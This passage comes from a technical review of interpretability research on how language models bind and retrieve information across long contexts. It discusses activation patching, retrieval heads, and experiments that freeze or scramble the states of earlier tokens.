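The f terms represent the words, and the b terms represent the pair. The model answers the question by looking for the country whose label matches the one on Bob's name.

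If this is right, a researcher should be able to exchange the labels without changing the words. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the states of the first and second countries over 500 samples, then subtracted the first average from the second to estimate the difference between their labels. The countries varied at random, so the parts representing the words cancelled out. They then added this difference to the first country's state and subtracted it from the second's.

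In LLaMA-30B, accuracy on the original pairs fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second. In the example, Alice would now be paired with Bangkok. Exchanging the labels on the names instead had the same effect. Exchanging both sets of labels made them match again and restored accuracy to at least 0.97, while adding random vectors of the same length barely changed accuracy.

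The labels also worked across tasks. In a version with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones from a task about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the task's own labels and 0.33 for guessing. But they also found a question-answering task in which the model bound items differently.

This is good evidence that tokens in the source text carry binding information in a form the model uses. But it doesn't show which layers hold this information, because Feng and Steinhardt changed each token's states at all layers at once.

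### An ordering direction in Llama2-7B

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) intervened at a single layer. Their prompts put seven objects in seven boxes, for example coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. Each prompt ended with "Box Z contains the". They collected the states of the box letter in that final phrase and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

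In Llama2-7B, one direction tracked the box's place in the list, most clearly in what the paper calls the middle layers, such as layer 8. Moving the state of "Z" one step along this direction at layer 8 changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "stone", and moving it two steps changed the answer to "map". Larger steps sometimes repeated or skipped an object, because the direction is continuous and has no sharp boundaries between places.

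The direction tracks order, not distance in tokens. Adding filler before the list moved every box later in the text but barely changed its position along the direction. The correlation with order also stayed strong when Dai and colleagues rewrote the text so that the objects were no longer in the boxes. The direction therefore seems to encode a place in a sequence, which the model can use to match a box with its contents.

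Layer 8 is a quarter of the way through this 32-layer model, earlier than the layers this report calls "middle". Dai and colleagues edited the box letter in the question, not the one in the list, so their result concerns how the model specifies what to look for. They acknowledge that it doesn't explain how the model encodes order in the source text.

### Three ways to find the right pair

Order alone works poorly for longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* found that models combine three ways of retrieving an item, in tests covering nine models, ten tasks and up to 20 groups of associated items. The researchers separated the three ways by choosing inputs for which each would give a different answer.

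Suppose the target says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the source, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers patched the source's last token into the target. The possible answers were:

- **Jam**, if the state contained the position of the pair. Ann was second in the source, and the second pair in the target is Joe and jam. This is the positional mechanism.
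- **Ale**, if the state contained the name "Ann", which the model then looked up in the target. This is the lexical mechanism.
- **Pie**, if the state contained a pointer to the word "pie". This is the reflexive mechanism.

The reflexive mechanism is useful because information only moves forward through a text. In "Tim loves tea", the state of "Tim" can't contain "tea", which comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model instead stores a pointer to "Tim" at the token "tea", then follows it when the question mentions tea.

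The positional mechanism dominated for the first and last groups in a list of 20, but it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in the middle, where the other two mechanisms mattered more. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched Gemma-2-2B's predictions with an average similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula using only position scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every item the same probability.

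The study also located these steps in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. In the listed items, the positional and lexical information that mattered was in layers 12 to 19, and the reflexive information was in layers 6 to 12. At the last token, binding information was in layers 16 to 18.

Part of the information reached the last token through the question. When the researchers stopped the last token, in layers 11 to 16, from attending to the item named in the question, accuracy fell from 98 to 37 percent. When they also blocked its attention to the token after that item, accuracy fell to 8 percent.

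The models switched abruptly from finding the right pair to having the answer. In one test, the source's answer was "cod", a word that didn't appear in the target. Patching the last layer before retrieval didn't make the model answer "cod", because the state contained only a pointer and the target had nothing for it to point to. Patching the next layer did produce "cod". The layer where this switch happened differed between the nine models but was the same across tasks within each model. This is some evidence against retrieval depth depending on the task, although all ten tasks were variants of binding and none involved continuing a story.

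### What the cache contains and what the model reads

If patching a token's cache entries has no effect, the entries might not contain the information, or the model might not read it. In *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, Wu and Shomali (2026) separated these possibilities by freezing the model that writes the cache and training only the part that reads it.

One of their prompts lists the contents of each box, followed by the instruction "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B" and a question about what Box F contains. The instruction doesn't mention any objects, but the model has already processed the descriptions when it reaches the instruction, so the instruction's cache entries might contain information about the objects.

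The unmodified model processes the text and writes the cache. Wu and Shomali then hide the descriptions from the question and answer tokens, leaving the swap instruction visible. They train an adapter, a small set of extra weights active only at the question and answer tokens. The adapter can't change the cache it reads, so any information it recovers must come from what the original model wrote.

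Three models named the right object at most 6 percent of the time without training and 75 to 100 percent of the time with it. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, with the descriptions visible during training, accuracy never exceeded 25 percent when the descriptions were hidden.

The cache therefore contained enough information to recover the answer, although the original models retrieved far less from it. Wu and Shomali note that the adapter might compute the answer from the cache and not just look it up. The adapter also failed on numbers far outside its training range, which a general lookup should have handled.

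A second task used short programs to test what the original models do with these cache entries. If a program sets b = 18 and c = 20, and the next line is "a = b + 1", the model should answer 19 when asked for a. Wu and Shomali replaced the cache entries for that line with entries from a prompt containing "a = c + 1" and the same values of b and c. The original Llama-3.1-8B then answered 21 in 64 percent of cases, up from about 1 percent. When they also hid the line "c = 20", it never answered 21. The new entries were directing the model to c, but the model was reading the value 20 from the line "c = 20".

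The trained readers could also recover the number directly. When every value was hidden, they gave the answer implied by the replaced entries about half the time, compared with 12 percent for the original model.

In Llama-3.1-8B, both kinds of information were in the cache entries for the variable name after the equals sign, in layers 12 to 15 of 32. In Mistral-7B, they were at the same token in layers 14 to 17. Overwriting that token's entries in layers 12 to 15 lowered the original Llama's accuracy from 99% to 24%, while overwriting them in layers 16 to 31 lowered it by at most one point.

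This result is directly relevant to the conjecture because the information included an exact number. At this source position, the number and the address that directs the model to it were in the same middle layers, and the late layers contributed almost nothing. But a two-digit number that fits in one token is much easier to store than a passkey. The original model also normally read the number from the line that first stated it, and the experiment didn't show which layers it used to do so.

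Wu and Shomali also tested short stories in which someone moves an object, hiding everything except the sentence about the move. The trained readers identified the object's earlier location in at least 97 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the original model. The model's record of a sentence can therefore include earlier events that the sentence doesn't mention, though Wu and Shomali did not test which layers held this information.

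### When the right value reaches the last token but the answer is wrong

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* examined failures at the end of this process. A typical prompt set KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", with filler after each, then asked for KEY1. The filler repeated the wrong word 12 times to encourage mistakes. The model had to choose its answer from about 50 words.

In Qwen2.5-3B, with 256 tokens of filler, a probe on the final layer recovered the right word in 74 percent of the cases where the model chose a wrong one. A probe on the middle layer recovered it in 8 percent, and guessing would give 2 percent. The exact word therefore seems to become readable at the last token somewhere in the upper half of the model. This is the best support for late extraction among these studies, but the researchers reported only the input, middle and final layers, so the word could have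 become readable just above the middle.

They then patched individual attention and feed-forward outputs from prompts with random filler into prompts with the misleading filler. If m is the score of the right word minus that of its competitor, the effect of a patch is:

restoration = (m_patched − m_misled) / (m_clean − m_misled)

A value of 1 means the patch fully repaired the difference, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative value means it increased the difference. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, patching the attention output at layer 33 of 36 gave 0.18, while patching the final feed-forward network gave −0.20. In Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding values for the final layer were 0.36 and −0.19.

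The researchers conclude that late attention restores the right binding and that late feed-forward networks corrupt it. The claim about attention is better supported. In the Llama model they tested, patching the final feed-forward network helped slightly. The negative values elsewhere came from inserting outputs from clean prompts, which is at best indirect evidence that the networks corrupt the answer. More importantly, the patching covered only the last eight layers, so it can show that late components matter, but not that they matter more than middle ones.

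*Legible Failures* (2026) tested models on lists of people or things with obligations, followed by distracting text. Here too, probes could often recover the right pair when the model answered wrongly. Intervening on the decoded state could change the output, which suggests that at least some of the information is in a form the model can use.

However, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compared probes with decoders that saw only the model's output scores for the candidate answers. It found no clear advantage for the probes on a sample of errors from late in training. In these errors, the right answer may have been visible in the output scores but scored slightly below another candidate, rather than being hidden in the model's states.

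### Two steps of one task

These experiments support a sequence in which the model first works out which item it needs and then retrieves it. The sequence often runs from the middle layers towards the late ones, but not at a fixed depth:

| Study and model | What the researchers changed | Layers where it mattered | Relative depth | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variengien and Winsor, Pythia-2.8b | The question, at the last token | 15–16 of 32 | 47–50% | Stories of about 130 words |
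| Dai and colleagues, Llama2-7B | Order, at the box letter in the question | 8 of 32 | 25% | Seven pairs |
| *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gemma-2-2B | Position and identity, at the listed items | 12–19 of 26 | 46–73% | Up to 20 groups |
| *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gemma-2-2B | Binding information, at the last token | 16–18 of 26 | 62–69% | Up to 20 groups, with up to 10,000 tokens of filler |
| Wu and Shomali, Llama-3.1-8B | The variable's address, in the cache | 12–15 of 32 | 38–47% | A few lines of code |

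This claim differs from the conjecture that two tasks depend on different layers. A prompt with several labelled passkeys requires both binding and retrieval, and a story may too. If Anna gave her key to Tom in chapter three, predicting his name after "She would have to call" requires identifying who has the key and then moving "Tom" to the last token. If both tasks used the same process, we would expect to find binding in the middle layers and retrieval above them.

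These results would support the conjecture only if story continuation depended less on the retrieval step. This is possible, since an earlier quarrel might make a whole conversation colder without the model needing to retrieve any particular word. But these experiments can't test this, because they all score a specific answer to a question or a short prompt rather than how well a model continues a story.

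They also provide little evidence about long contexts. Feng and Steinhardt used only two or three pairs, and the patching in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* used 256 tokens of filler, while passkey tests often run to tens of thousands of tokens. The main exception is the 10,000-token test in *Mixing Mechanisms*, where the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became much less precise for the first half of the list. This shows that distance changes how a model finds an item, but not whether distance also moves retrieval to deeper layers. Bogdan's probes suggest that it might, since 100 words of filler were enough to make earlier information clearest in deeper layers.

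## Attention heads that copy from distant text

Only attention can bring a distant name or number to the last token, so some attention heads must perform the retrieval step that activation patching revealed. Researchers identify these heads by recording where each head attends while the model copies an answer. If nearly all of them were in late layers, that would appear to support the second half of the conjecture.

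### The retrieval score

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, introduced the standard measure. In needle-in-a-haystack tests with a short sentence as the needle, they recorded which token in the text received the most attention from each head as the model produced each token of its answer. A head copies a token if its attention peaks inside the needle, on the same token that the model is producing. Its retrieval score is:

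score(h) = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

Here k is the set of tokens in the needle, and g_h is the set of tokens that head h copied.

Suppose the needle is "eat figs by the canal", with one token per word, and the model repeats it correctly. One head might behave like this:

| Token the model produces | Where the head's attention peaks | Copied? |
|---|---|---|
| eat | "eat" in the needle | Yes |
| figs | "figs" in the needle | Yes |
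| by | The marker that opens the text | No |
| the | A "the" in the filler | No |
| canal | "canal" in the needle | Yes |

The head copied three of the five tokens, so its score is 0.6. A second head might give half its attention to the opening marker at every step and 30 percent to the needle. Its score would be 0, because no token in the needle ever receives the most attention.

Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was at least 0.1. In models from the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, 3 to 6 percent of heads qualified, and 45 to 73 percent scored exactly zero.

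That share depends partly on how a model's designers divide its attention into heads. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compared models of the same size with different head widths. Models with fewer, wider heads had about as many retrieval heads as the others, so retrieval heads made up a larger share of their total. These models also retrieved better from long contexts.

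### The depth of copying heads

Wu and colleagues show each model's scores as a heatmap of layers and heads, but they don't summarize the scores by depth. They report that the correlation between heatmaps was above 0.8 for a base model and versions of it with further training, but below 0.1 for models from different families.

The families could have their retrieval heads in the same layers despite the low correlation, because heads within a layer have no natural order. Suppose two models each have 32 layers of 32 heads, and 5 percent of each model's heads are retrieval heads, scattered at random within the same eight layers. The expected correlation between their maps of retrieval heads would be only about 0.16.

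Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) report depth more explicitly in *Full Attention Strikes Back*. They placed the same passage at the beginning and end of a long document and measured how much each head attended from the second copy to the first. In two 48-layer Qwen3 models, the high-scoring heads were "almost exclusively in the latter half". The latter half includes half of the middle layers and all the late ones. Oskin's distant-reading heads in Mistral-7B, in layers 15 to 22 of 32, were also nearly all in the latter half, but only the top one was in a late layer.

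Zhou and colleagues also examined three retrieval heads in detail. With 64,000 tokens of context, a head in layer 43 put 90 percent of its attention on 21 tokens, while one in layer 24 spread the same share over 24,621. This resembles the conjecture, with broad attention halfway up the model and precise attention near the top. But the third head, in layer 2, also had broad attention, and three chosen examples can't establish a trend.

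One study found that a retrieval head's focus depends on the query. In its examples, a needle-in-a-haystack question concentrated 96.6 percent of the attention on two tokens, while the word "Galápagos" in a long passage spread 90 percent of it over about 8,000 tokens, many of them related in meaning. If one head can attend both exactly and broadly, the two kinds of reading don't need separate layers.

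### What happens without these heads

To test whether models need their retrieval heads, Wu and colleagues masked them by setting their output to zero. When they masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Masking the same number of random heads lowered the score much less.

The failures were gradual. One needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. With some retrieval heads masked, the model's answer included the sandwich but left out the park. With more masked, the model gave a different answer in fluent English, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

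Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B on other tasks. Masking retrieval heads lowered its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by up to 23.1 percent on questions about recent news articles. On reasoning benchmarks, masking had little effect when the model answered immediately, but it lowered performance considerably when the model wrote out its reasoning first. They suggest that written reasoning requires the model to keep referring back to the question and its earlier steps.

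Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used masking to improve models. They generated one answer from the normal model and another with its retrieval heads masked, then trained the model to prefer the first. The prompts were short, averaging about 64 tokens in the main Llama experiment. As a control, they repeated the training but masked the same number of other heads instead.

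These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on HELMET, a set of long-context tests, with 128,000 tokens of input:

| Task | Before training | Retrieval heads masked | Other heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tasks | 46.4 | 48.7 | 47.2 |
| Ranking passages by relevance | 13.7 | 18.2 | 11.4 |
| Writing with citations | 3.1 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Summarization | 27.8 | 33.5 | 34.6 |

Retrieval heads specifically helped with ranking and citation, which require the model to keep track of particular passages, while summarization improved just as much in the control. This suggests that retrieval heads matter less for capturing the gist of a text. However, summarizing a text is different from continuing a story, and each result comes from a single training run.

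Training mainly strengthened the heads that Ma and Okazaki had masked, raising their average retrieval score by 0.051, compared with 0.001 for the other heads. Qwen3-8B, whose retrieval scores were less concentrated in a few heads, improved only from 44.7 to 45.6, about the same as its control. Ma and Okazaki selected heads by the original copying score and analysed them by rank, so their results don't show whether the useful heads were in middle or late layers.

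Their examples also show that models need these heads for short texts. When asked to introduce a company called Chengdu Push Biotechnology, the Llama model with these heads masked shortened the name to "Chengdu". Masking more than 60 heads reduced its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark to below 10 percent. So if masking these heads made a model worse at continuing a novel, the cause might be general damage rather than lost access to distant text.

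### Scoring heads for meaning or reasoning

The copying score gives no credit to a head that attends to the right sentence but not to the exact word. In *CompressKV*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed a semantic retrieval score that does:

semantic score(h) = Σₜ I[yₜ ∈ A] Σⱼ∈A aₜⱼ

Here A is the answer in the text, yₜ is the token the model produces at step t, and aₜⱼ is the head's attention to token j. The indicator I is 1 when yₜ belongs to the answer and 0 otherwise. In the example about figs, the second head put 30 percent of its attention on the needle at each of five steps, so its semantic score is 1.5 even though its copying score is 0.

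This score identified heads in early and late layers that the copying score had missed, including heads in layers 4 and 26 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 7 of Mistral-7B (both models have 32 layers, numbered from zero). Semantic retrieval heads therefore aren't confined to the middle layers. However, the term "semantic" overstates what the score measures, which is still attention to the words of an answer while the model is repeating it.

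In *Not All Heads Matter*, Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) changed both the needle and the scoring method. One of their questions asks for the favourite thing of the younger of two people. The model has to work out who is younger before it can retrieve the answer, and the needle includes the other person's favourite thing as a distraction. A head's score increases with the attention it gives to any part of the correct answer.

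These retrieval-reasoning heads partly overlapped with the copying heads, but the retrieval-reasoning scores were spread over many more heads. Fu and colleagues present the distributions as heatmaps without comparing their depths, so there is no clear evidence that the reasoning heads are in different layers from the copying heads.

They then compressed the KV cache, keeping more entries for heads with higher scores. With an average of 128 entries kept per head, Llama-3-8B averaged 30.4 on six question-answering datasets using the copying score and 32.0 using the retrieval-reasoning score. With the full cache, it averaged 32.9.

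Results on NarrativeQA, the set of questions about stories, were mixed. Llama got 23.5 using the copying score and 21.8 using the retrieval-reasoning score, while Mistral-7B got 24.0 and 25.0. If understanding stories depended on a separate set of reasoning heads, the retrieval-reasoning score should have had a more consistent advantage.

*DySCO* uses another type, query-focused retrieval heads, which researchers select by how much attention each head directs from a question to the relevant text in realistic tasks. The model doesn't have to copy anything, but the method still requires a question, which a story doesn't provide.

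### Removing attention from hybrid models

Researchers can use hybrid models to test whether retrieval needs attention at all. These models replace some attention layers with layers that need less computation, often recurrent layers, which compress everything the model has read into a state of fixed size. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) tested two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba-Mini-1.6 on texts of up to 4,096 tokens.

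Disabling all the attention heads reduced needle accuracy to 0 percent in all three models. Repeating the text and question in the prompt, which helps purely recurrent models, didn't restore it. The recurrent layers apparently could not retrieve the needle on their own.

Michalak and Abreu report that Jamba achieved near-perfect retrieval with only five of the 32 heads in each attention layer, or about 15 percent. However, they also report that accuracy declines below 27 heads and drops sharply at six, which is inconsistent with that threshold.

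They kept the heads with the lowest entropy, which concentrated their attention on the fewest tokens. Entropy doesn't measure copying, since a head that always attends to the opening marker would also have low entropy. The 15 percent therefore isn't directly comparable with the 3 to 6 percent that Wu and colleagues found.

Zhou and colleagues arrived at the same share in ordinary transformers. They let 15 percent of heads use distant text and limited the rest to the opening tokens and the most recent 8,192. After brief retraining, the models performed almost as well as before. When only 10 percent of heads could use distant text, accuracy fell from 98.8 to 97.4 on a test with several needles and from 88.2 to 79.3 on mathematics questions.

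Disabling attention in Jamba also lowered scores on tasks other than retrieval. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, fell by about 42 points with no attention and by six with five heads per layer still active. Scores on GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks, fell by less than ten points in both cases.

In the smaller RecurrentGemma model, hiding the needle from the attention heads while the model was answering reduced accuracy from 50.3 percent to 3.7 percent. Hiding it only while the model read the prompt raised accuracy above normal, to 63.0 percent, so the model didn't need to copy the needle's content to other tokens in advance. It mostly retrieved the needle while producing the answer.

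These experiments show that retrieval needs attention, but they don't show at what depth, because Michalak and Abreu reduced the heads in all of Jamba's attention layers together. Those layers are at four depths, between 12.5 and 87.5 percent of the way up the model.

### How retrieval heads form during training

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small hybrid models from scratch in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. Every second layer had full attention, and the other layers were either recurrent or attended only to a window of recent tokens.

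Limiting the full-attention layers to about 2,048 tokens made the models much worse at predicting words that depended on distant text. The same limit on the other layers made little difference. The full-attention layers therefore supplied most of the information from distant text, even in hybrids whose recurrent layers could in principle carry it over any distance.

Retrieval heads formed later in models with larger windows. With a 2,048-token window, the main retrieval head didn't begin to train effectively until about step 1,500, later than with windows of 128 or 512 tokens. Qiao and colleagues explain that a large window already contains most of the text that helps predict the next word, so the full-attention layers gain little from learning long-range retrieval. With enough training, the different designs reached similar long-context performance.

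Wu and colleagues found retrieval heads even in models trained only on short contexts, and the heads stayed mostly the same after later long-context training.

Qiao and colleagues also trained probes on the last token of a question to predict which of eight numbers the text contained. In an 18-layer model with full attention throughout, accuracy rose from 16.5 percent at the ninth layer, close to chance, to 95.3 percent at the eleventh, which is 61 percent of the way up. It then fell to 74.9 percent by the last layer. In the hybrids, accuracy rose almost only at full-attention layers in the middle of the network.

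An exact number was therefore easiest to decode just above the middle of the model, earlier than the conjecture predicts. The decline afterwards is weaker evidence, because the eight numbers differed only in their last digit. The last token of the question is used to predict how the number begins, so preserving that difference in the late layers would have helped little. These models also had well under a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

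### From copying heads to "late layers extract"

Late layers wouldn't necessarily specialize in extraction even if they contained every copying head. Researchers found these heads by searching for copying, so the search can't show what other heads in the same layers do with distant text. To show a division of labour, they would also have to search for heads that help continue a story and find those in lower layers. The closest result is from Feucht and colleagues, who found that concept-copying heads were generally in lower layers than token-copying heads, but only in short prompts.

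A high copying score also doesn't show that a head found the answer. Suppose a head in layer 16 copies "canal" to the last token. The last token's state now resembles "canal", so a head in layer 28 may attend to the same word in the document and receive a high score too. The later head might strengthen the prediction or add almost nothing. Masking middle and late retrieval heads separately could distinguish these cases, but these studies masked heads by rank or across all attention layers at once.

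Whole layers are also too coarse a unit. Ma and Okazaki masked 40 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. Even if all 40 were in ten layers, those layers would still average 28 other heads each, plus a feed-forward network. Removing one of these layers risks general damage. It could also do little harm if retrieval heads in other layers compensated, and a researcher might then wrongly conclude that the layer played no part. Experiments that prune whole layers have both problems unless they also test the retrieval heads separately.

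## Scrambling or freezing the states of earlier text

Masking removes an attention head that reads the text. Researchers can instead keep every head and change the states the heads read. If a model still answers correctly after researchers destroy the states of all earlier text at layer 20, it had already collected the information needed for the answer in the layers below.

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) altered the states of earlier text in several ways. Their results are the main support for the gather-first, consolidate-later account.

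### Four manipulations

The harshest manipulation replaced the state of every token before the current one with noise at a single layer, k, then let the layers above run normally. Some of the replacement vectors were random numbers, rescaled to the length of the original state. Others were the original state with its numbers shuffled, so that (3, 0, −1, 2) might become (0, 2, 3, −1). If the model still produces the answer, the current token's state already contained the information needed from earlier tokens by layer k.

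Freezing keeps the real states but stops updating them. For every earlier token i and every layer ℓ above k, the state stays as it was at layer k:

x_i^ℓ = x_i^k

The upper layers still compute keys and values from the frozen states, and the current token still attends to them. If freezing doesn't change the answer, it therefore shows that the earlier tokens needed no processing above layer k, but the current token might still be attending to them in the last layer.

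Adding noise to the states of earlier text shows the layer by which the reading position has finished taking information from them. Freezing those states instead tests how early they are ready to be read. The difference matters for the conjecture because freezing could do no harm even if late layers extracted every exact string from a document, as long as the middle layers had already put the strings in a usable form.

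The third manipulation is activation patching at the source position. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used the prompt "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the state of "Italy" at a given layer with the state of "France" from another prompt. If the model answers "Paris", it had not finished taking information from the country's position by that layer, whereas an answer of "Rome" means it had.

Finally, they skipped attention from layer k upward and kept only the feed-forward networks, so that no token could receive anything from another.

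When an answer is several words long, the earlier tokens include the document, the question and the words the model has already generated, so these experiments don't isolate distant text.

### Results on four tasks

The researchers tested Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B on the three text tasks. These models were too poor at arithmetic for the arithmetic task, so the researchers used Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics. Each model has 32 layers. In SQuAD, the question-answering task, every answer is an exact phrase from an accompanying paragraph.

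| Task | Examples | Freezing is harmless from | Noise is harmless from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 194 | About layer 15 | Layers 20–25 |
| Single-digit sums (Llemma) | 110 with two terms, 1,210 with three | Layer 16 | The top 10% of layers |
| SQuAD | 1,000 | About layer 20 in Llama2, 25 in Yi, 30 in Mistral | Layers 25–27 in Llama2; never fully in the others |
| News summaries | 100 | Layer 20 in Llama2; near the top in Yi; never quite in Mistral | Near the top in Yi; never in the others |

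On capitals, accuracy usually jumped from near chance to near normal within a few layers. Patching gave similar results. The models answered "Paris" when the patch was in the lower two thirds of the network and "Rome" when it was higher. But this task hardly tests extraction, because "Rome" isn't in the prompt. The model only has to read which country the question names and recall the capital from training.

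Of the four tasks, SQuAD is the closest to passkey retrieval. All three models needed a later freezing point for SQuAD than for capitals, and Llama2 recovered from noise only when the noise began about 80 percent of the way through the layers. Some of the reading that produces exact answers therefore seems to happen in late layers, as the conjecture predicts.

Under the conjecture, a task based on meaning should also be less sensitive to late noise. News summarization is the nearest example here, and the results differ by model. Llama2 withstood late noise on SQuAD but not on summaries. According to the paper's text, Yi withstood it on summaries but not on SQuAD, though a figure caption says that no model withstood noise on summaries. Mistral withstood it on neither task.

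Summarization doesn't test meaning alone, either. The researchers scored it with ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, so copying names from the article raises the score. A summary is also much longer than a SQuAD answer, and noise affects its earlier words at every step, so small errors can build up.

On arithmetic, Llemma did as well as usual with states frozen from halfway up, but skipping attention reduced it to chance in all cases. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that every number in a sum is critical, so the model has to use attention all the way through. This explanation doesn't fit the highest layers well, because scrambling all earlier tokens in the top 10 percent of the model did no harm, so Llemma no longer needed to read the numbers there. A likelier cause of failure in those layers is that skipping attention also removes what a token's attention passes on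 from the token itself, which gives the feed-forward networks above an input unlike any they had in training.

### States the model never meets

Noise has the same problem to a greater degree. A random vector may have the right length, but its direction is almost certainly unlike that of any state the model produces. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any fixed direction typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The layers above were never trained on such vectors and turn them into arbitrary keys and values.

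The current token can't ignore the scrambled states, because its attention weights must sum to one. Noise also destroys the state of the opening marker, where attention heads usually put their weight when they have nothing to contribute. These heads may then spread their weight over meaningless values and add the result to the current token. This contamination could cause a wrong answer even if the model had already gathered all the information it needed.

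Indirect evidence suggests that the opening marker matters. Oh, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding*, trained models whose upper layers had no access to the prompt. Restoring the marker alone in those layers recovered most of the lost performance.

In a noise experiment, a correct answer is therefore more informative than a wrong one. If a model answers correctly despite noise at layer 22, that is good evidence that it had already extracted what it needed from the earlier text. A wrong answer could mean that the model still needed the text or that the noise disrupted the model itself.

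A milder replacement gives an idea of how much this matters. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) replaced one token's state at a time with the average state for that layer, which removes the token's information but leaves a more typical vector. In an arithmetic example on Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the answer's probabilities only when done in the lower half of the model, whereas Llemma was sensitive to noise until the top 10 percent. The models and prompts were different, and replacing one token is gentler than replacing all of them, but the gap is large.

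Freezing is even less disruptive, because it uses real states from the same text. Each layer only adds to the state it receives, so the state at layer 16 is usually a reasonable substitute for the one at layer 17. It is a worse substitute for the state at layer 31, which normally contains the output of 15 more layers.

### Freezing in newer models

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used models from 2023 and short inputs. Later studies have found much the same in newer models, though most of those studies also used short or medium-length prompts.

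Csordás and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B on ten school mathematics problems. They skipped one layer for all tokens up to a random point, then measured the effect on the tokens after that point. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model barely changed the computations for those later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. When they also skipped the layer for the current token, late layers mattered about as much to the prediction as earlier ones.

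He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *POP*, used the same asymmetry to make models faster. They froze the prompt's states over roughly the last third of the layers but ran the last prompt token and every generated token through the whole model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, fell from 55.7 to 53.5, and the score on school mathematics fell from 79.7 to 77.3. Another method, ShortGPT, removed a quarter of the layers for every token and reduced those scores to 3.8 and 0.4. The two methods don't remove exactly the same layers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A model needs its late layers much more for producing an answer than for processing the text it is answering from.

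### Freezing only the distant text

Johnston and Smith (2026), in *RidgeFill*, come closest to repeating the freezing experiment at long context. They tested freezing as one way to avoid running long prompts through the upper layers. They ran the last 4,096 tokens, including the question, through the whole model, so only distant text had frozen states. For comparison, they also hid the distant text from the upper layers completely.

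They measured two things:

- Needle retrieval in inputs of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, counting only samples in which every needle was in the frozen part.
- Prediction loss on "key tokens" in long documents. These are tokens whose loss rises by more than 2 nats when the model can see only the last 4,096 tokens, so they are the ones that distant text helps most.

The following results are for freezing from three eighths of the way up, with retrieval at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens:

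| Model | Retrieval: normal | Retrieval: frozen | Retrieval: hidden | Added key-token loss: frozen | Added key-token loss: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% | 11.6% | 0% | 2.22 nats | 5.40 nats |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.8% | 80.4% | 0% | 1.55 nats | 2.76 nats |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.7% | 44.0% | 0% | 1.83 nats | 3.07 nats |

Dividing the damage from freezing by the damage from hiding the text allows a comparison between tasks. In Llama, freezing did 88 percent as much damage as hiding on retrieval but only 41 percent as much on key tokens. In Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid in which most layers are recurrent, the share was lower on retrieval (19 percent) than on key tokens (56 percent). In Qwen3-8B, the two tasks were similar, at 55 percent on retrieval and 60 percent on key tokens.

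So the effect of freezing depended on the task in two of the models, but in opposite directions, as one would expect if no pattern holds across models. This is only a rough test of the conjecture, because there were between 344 and 605 key tokens per model, and prose was one of six kinds of document, alongside papers, chats, legal texts, encyclopedia articles and code. Many key tokens may also be repeated names, which a model could predict by copying.

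The differences between models shrank when freezing began at a later layer. Llama retrieved 11.6 percent with states frozen from layer 12, 83.6 percent from layer 16, and 95.0 percent from layer 20. Qwen3-8B retrieved 98.9 percent with states frozen from layer 22 of 36, about the same as without freezing. Johnston and Smith also tested the *POP* setting, which freezes only the last third of the layers but for every token except the prompt's last. It raised key-token loss by about a quarter of a nat in all three models.

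By about 60 percent of the way up the layers, the distant text was almost ready for exact retrieval. This is consistent with Wu and Shomali's experiments on the same Llama model, where the cache entries that mattered were in layers 12 to 15. These results rule out a version of the conjecture in which exact strings only become available in the late-layer states of the source text, but they don't show whether late layers retrieve the strings.

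### When freezing fails but the information is there

Freezing can also mislead. Johnston and Smith fitted a linear map for each upper layer, which predicts the state that layer would normally receive from the state at the freezing point:

x̂_ℓ = A_ℓ x_k + b_ℓ

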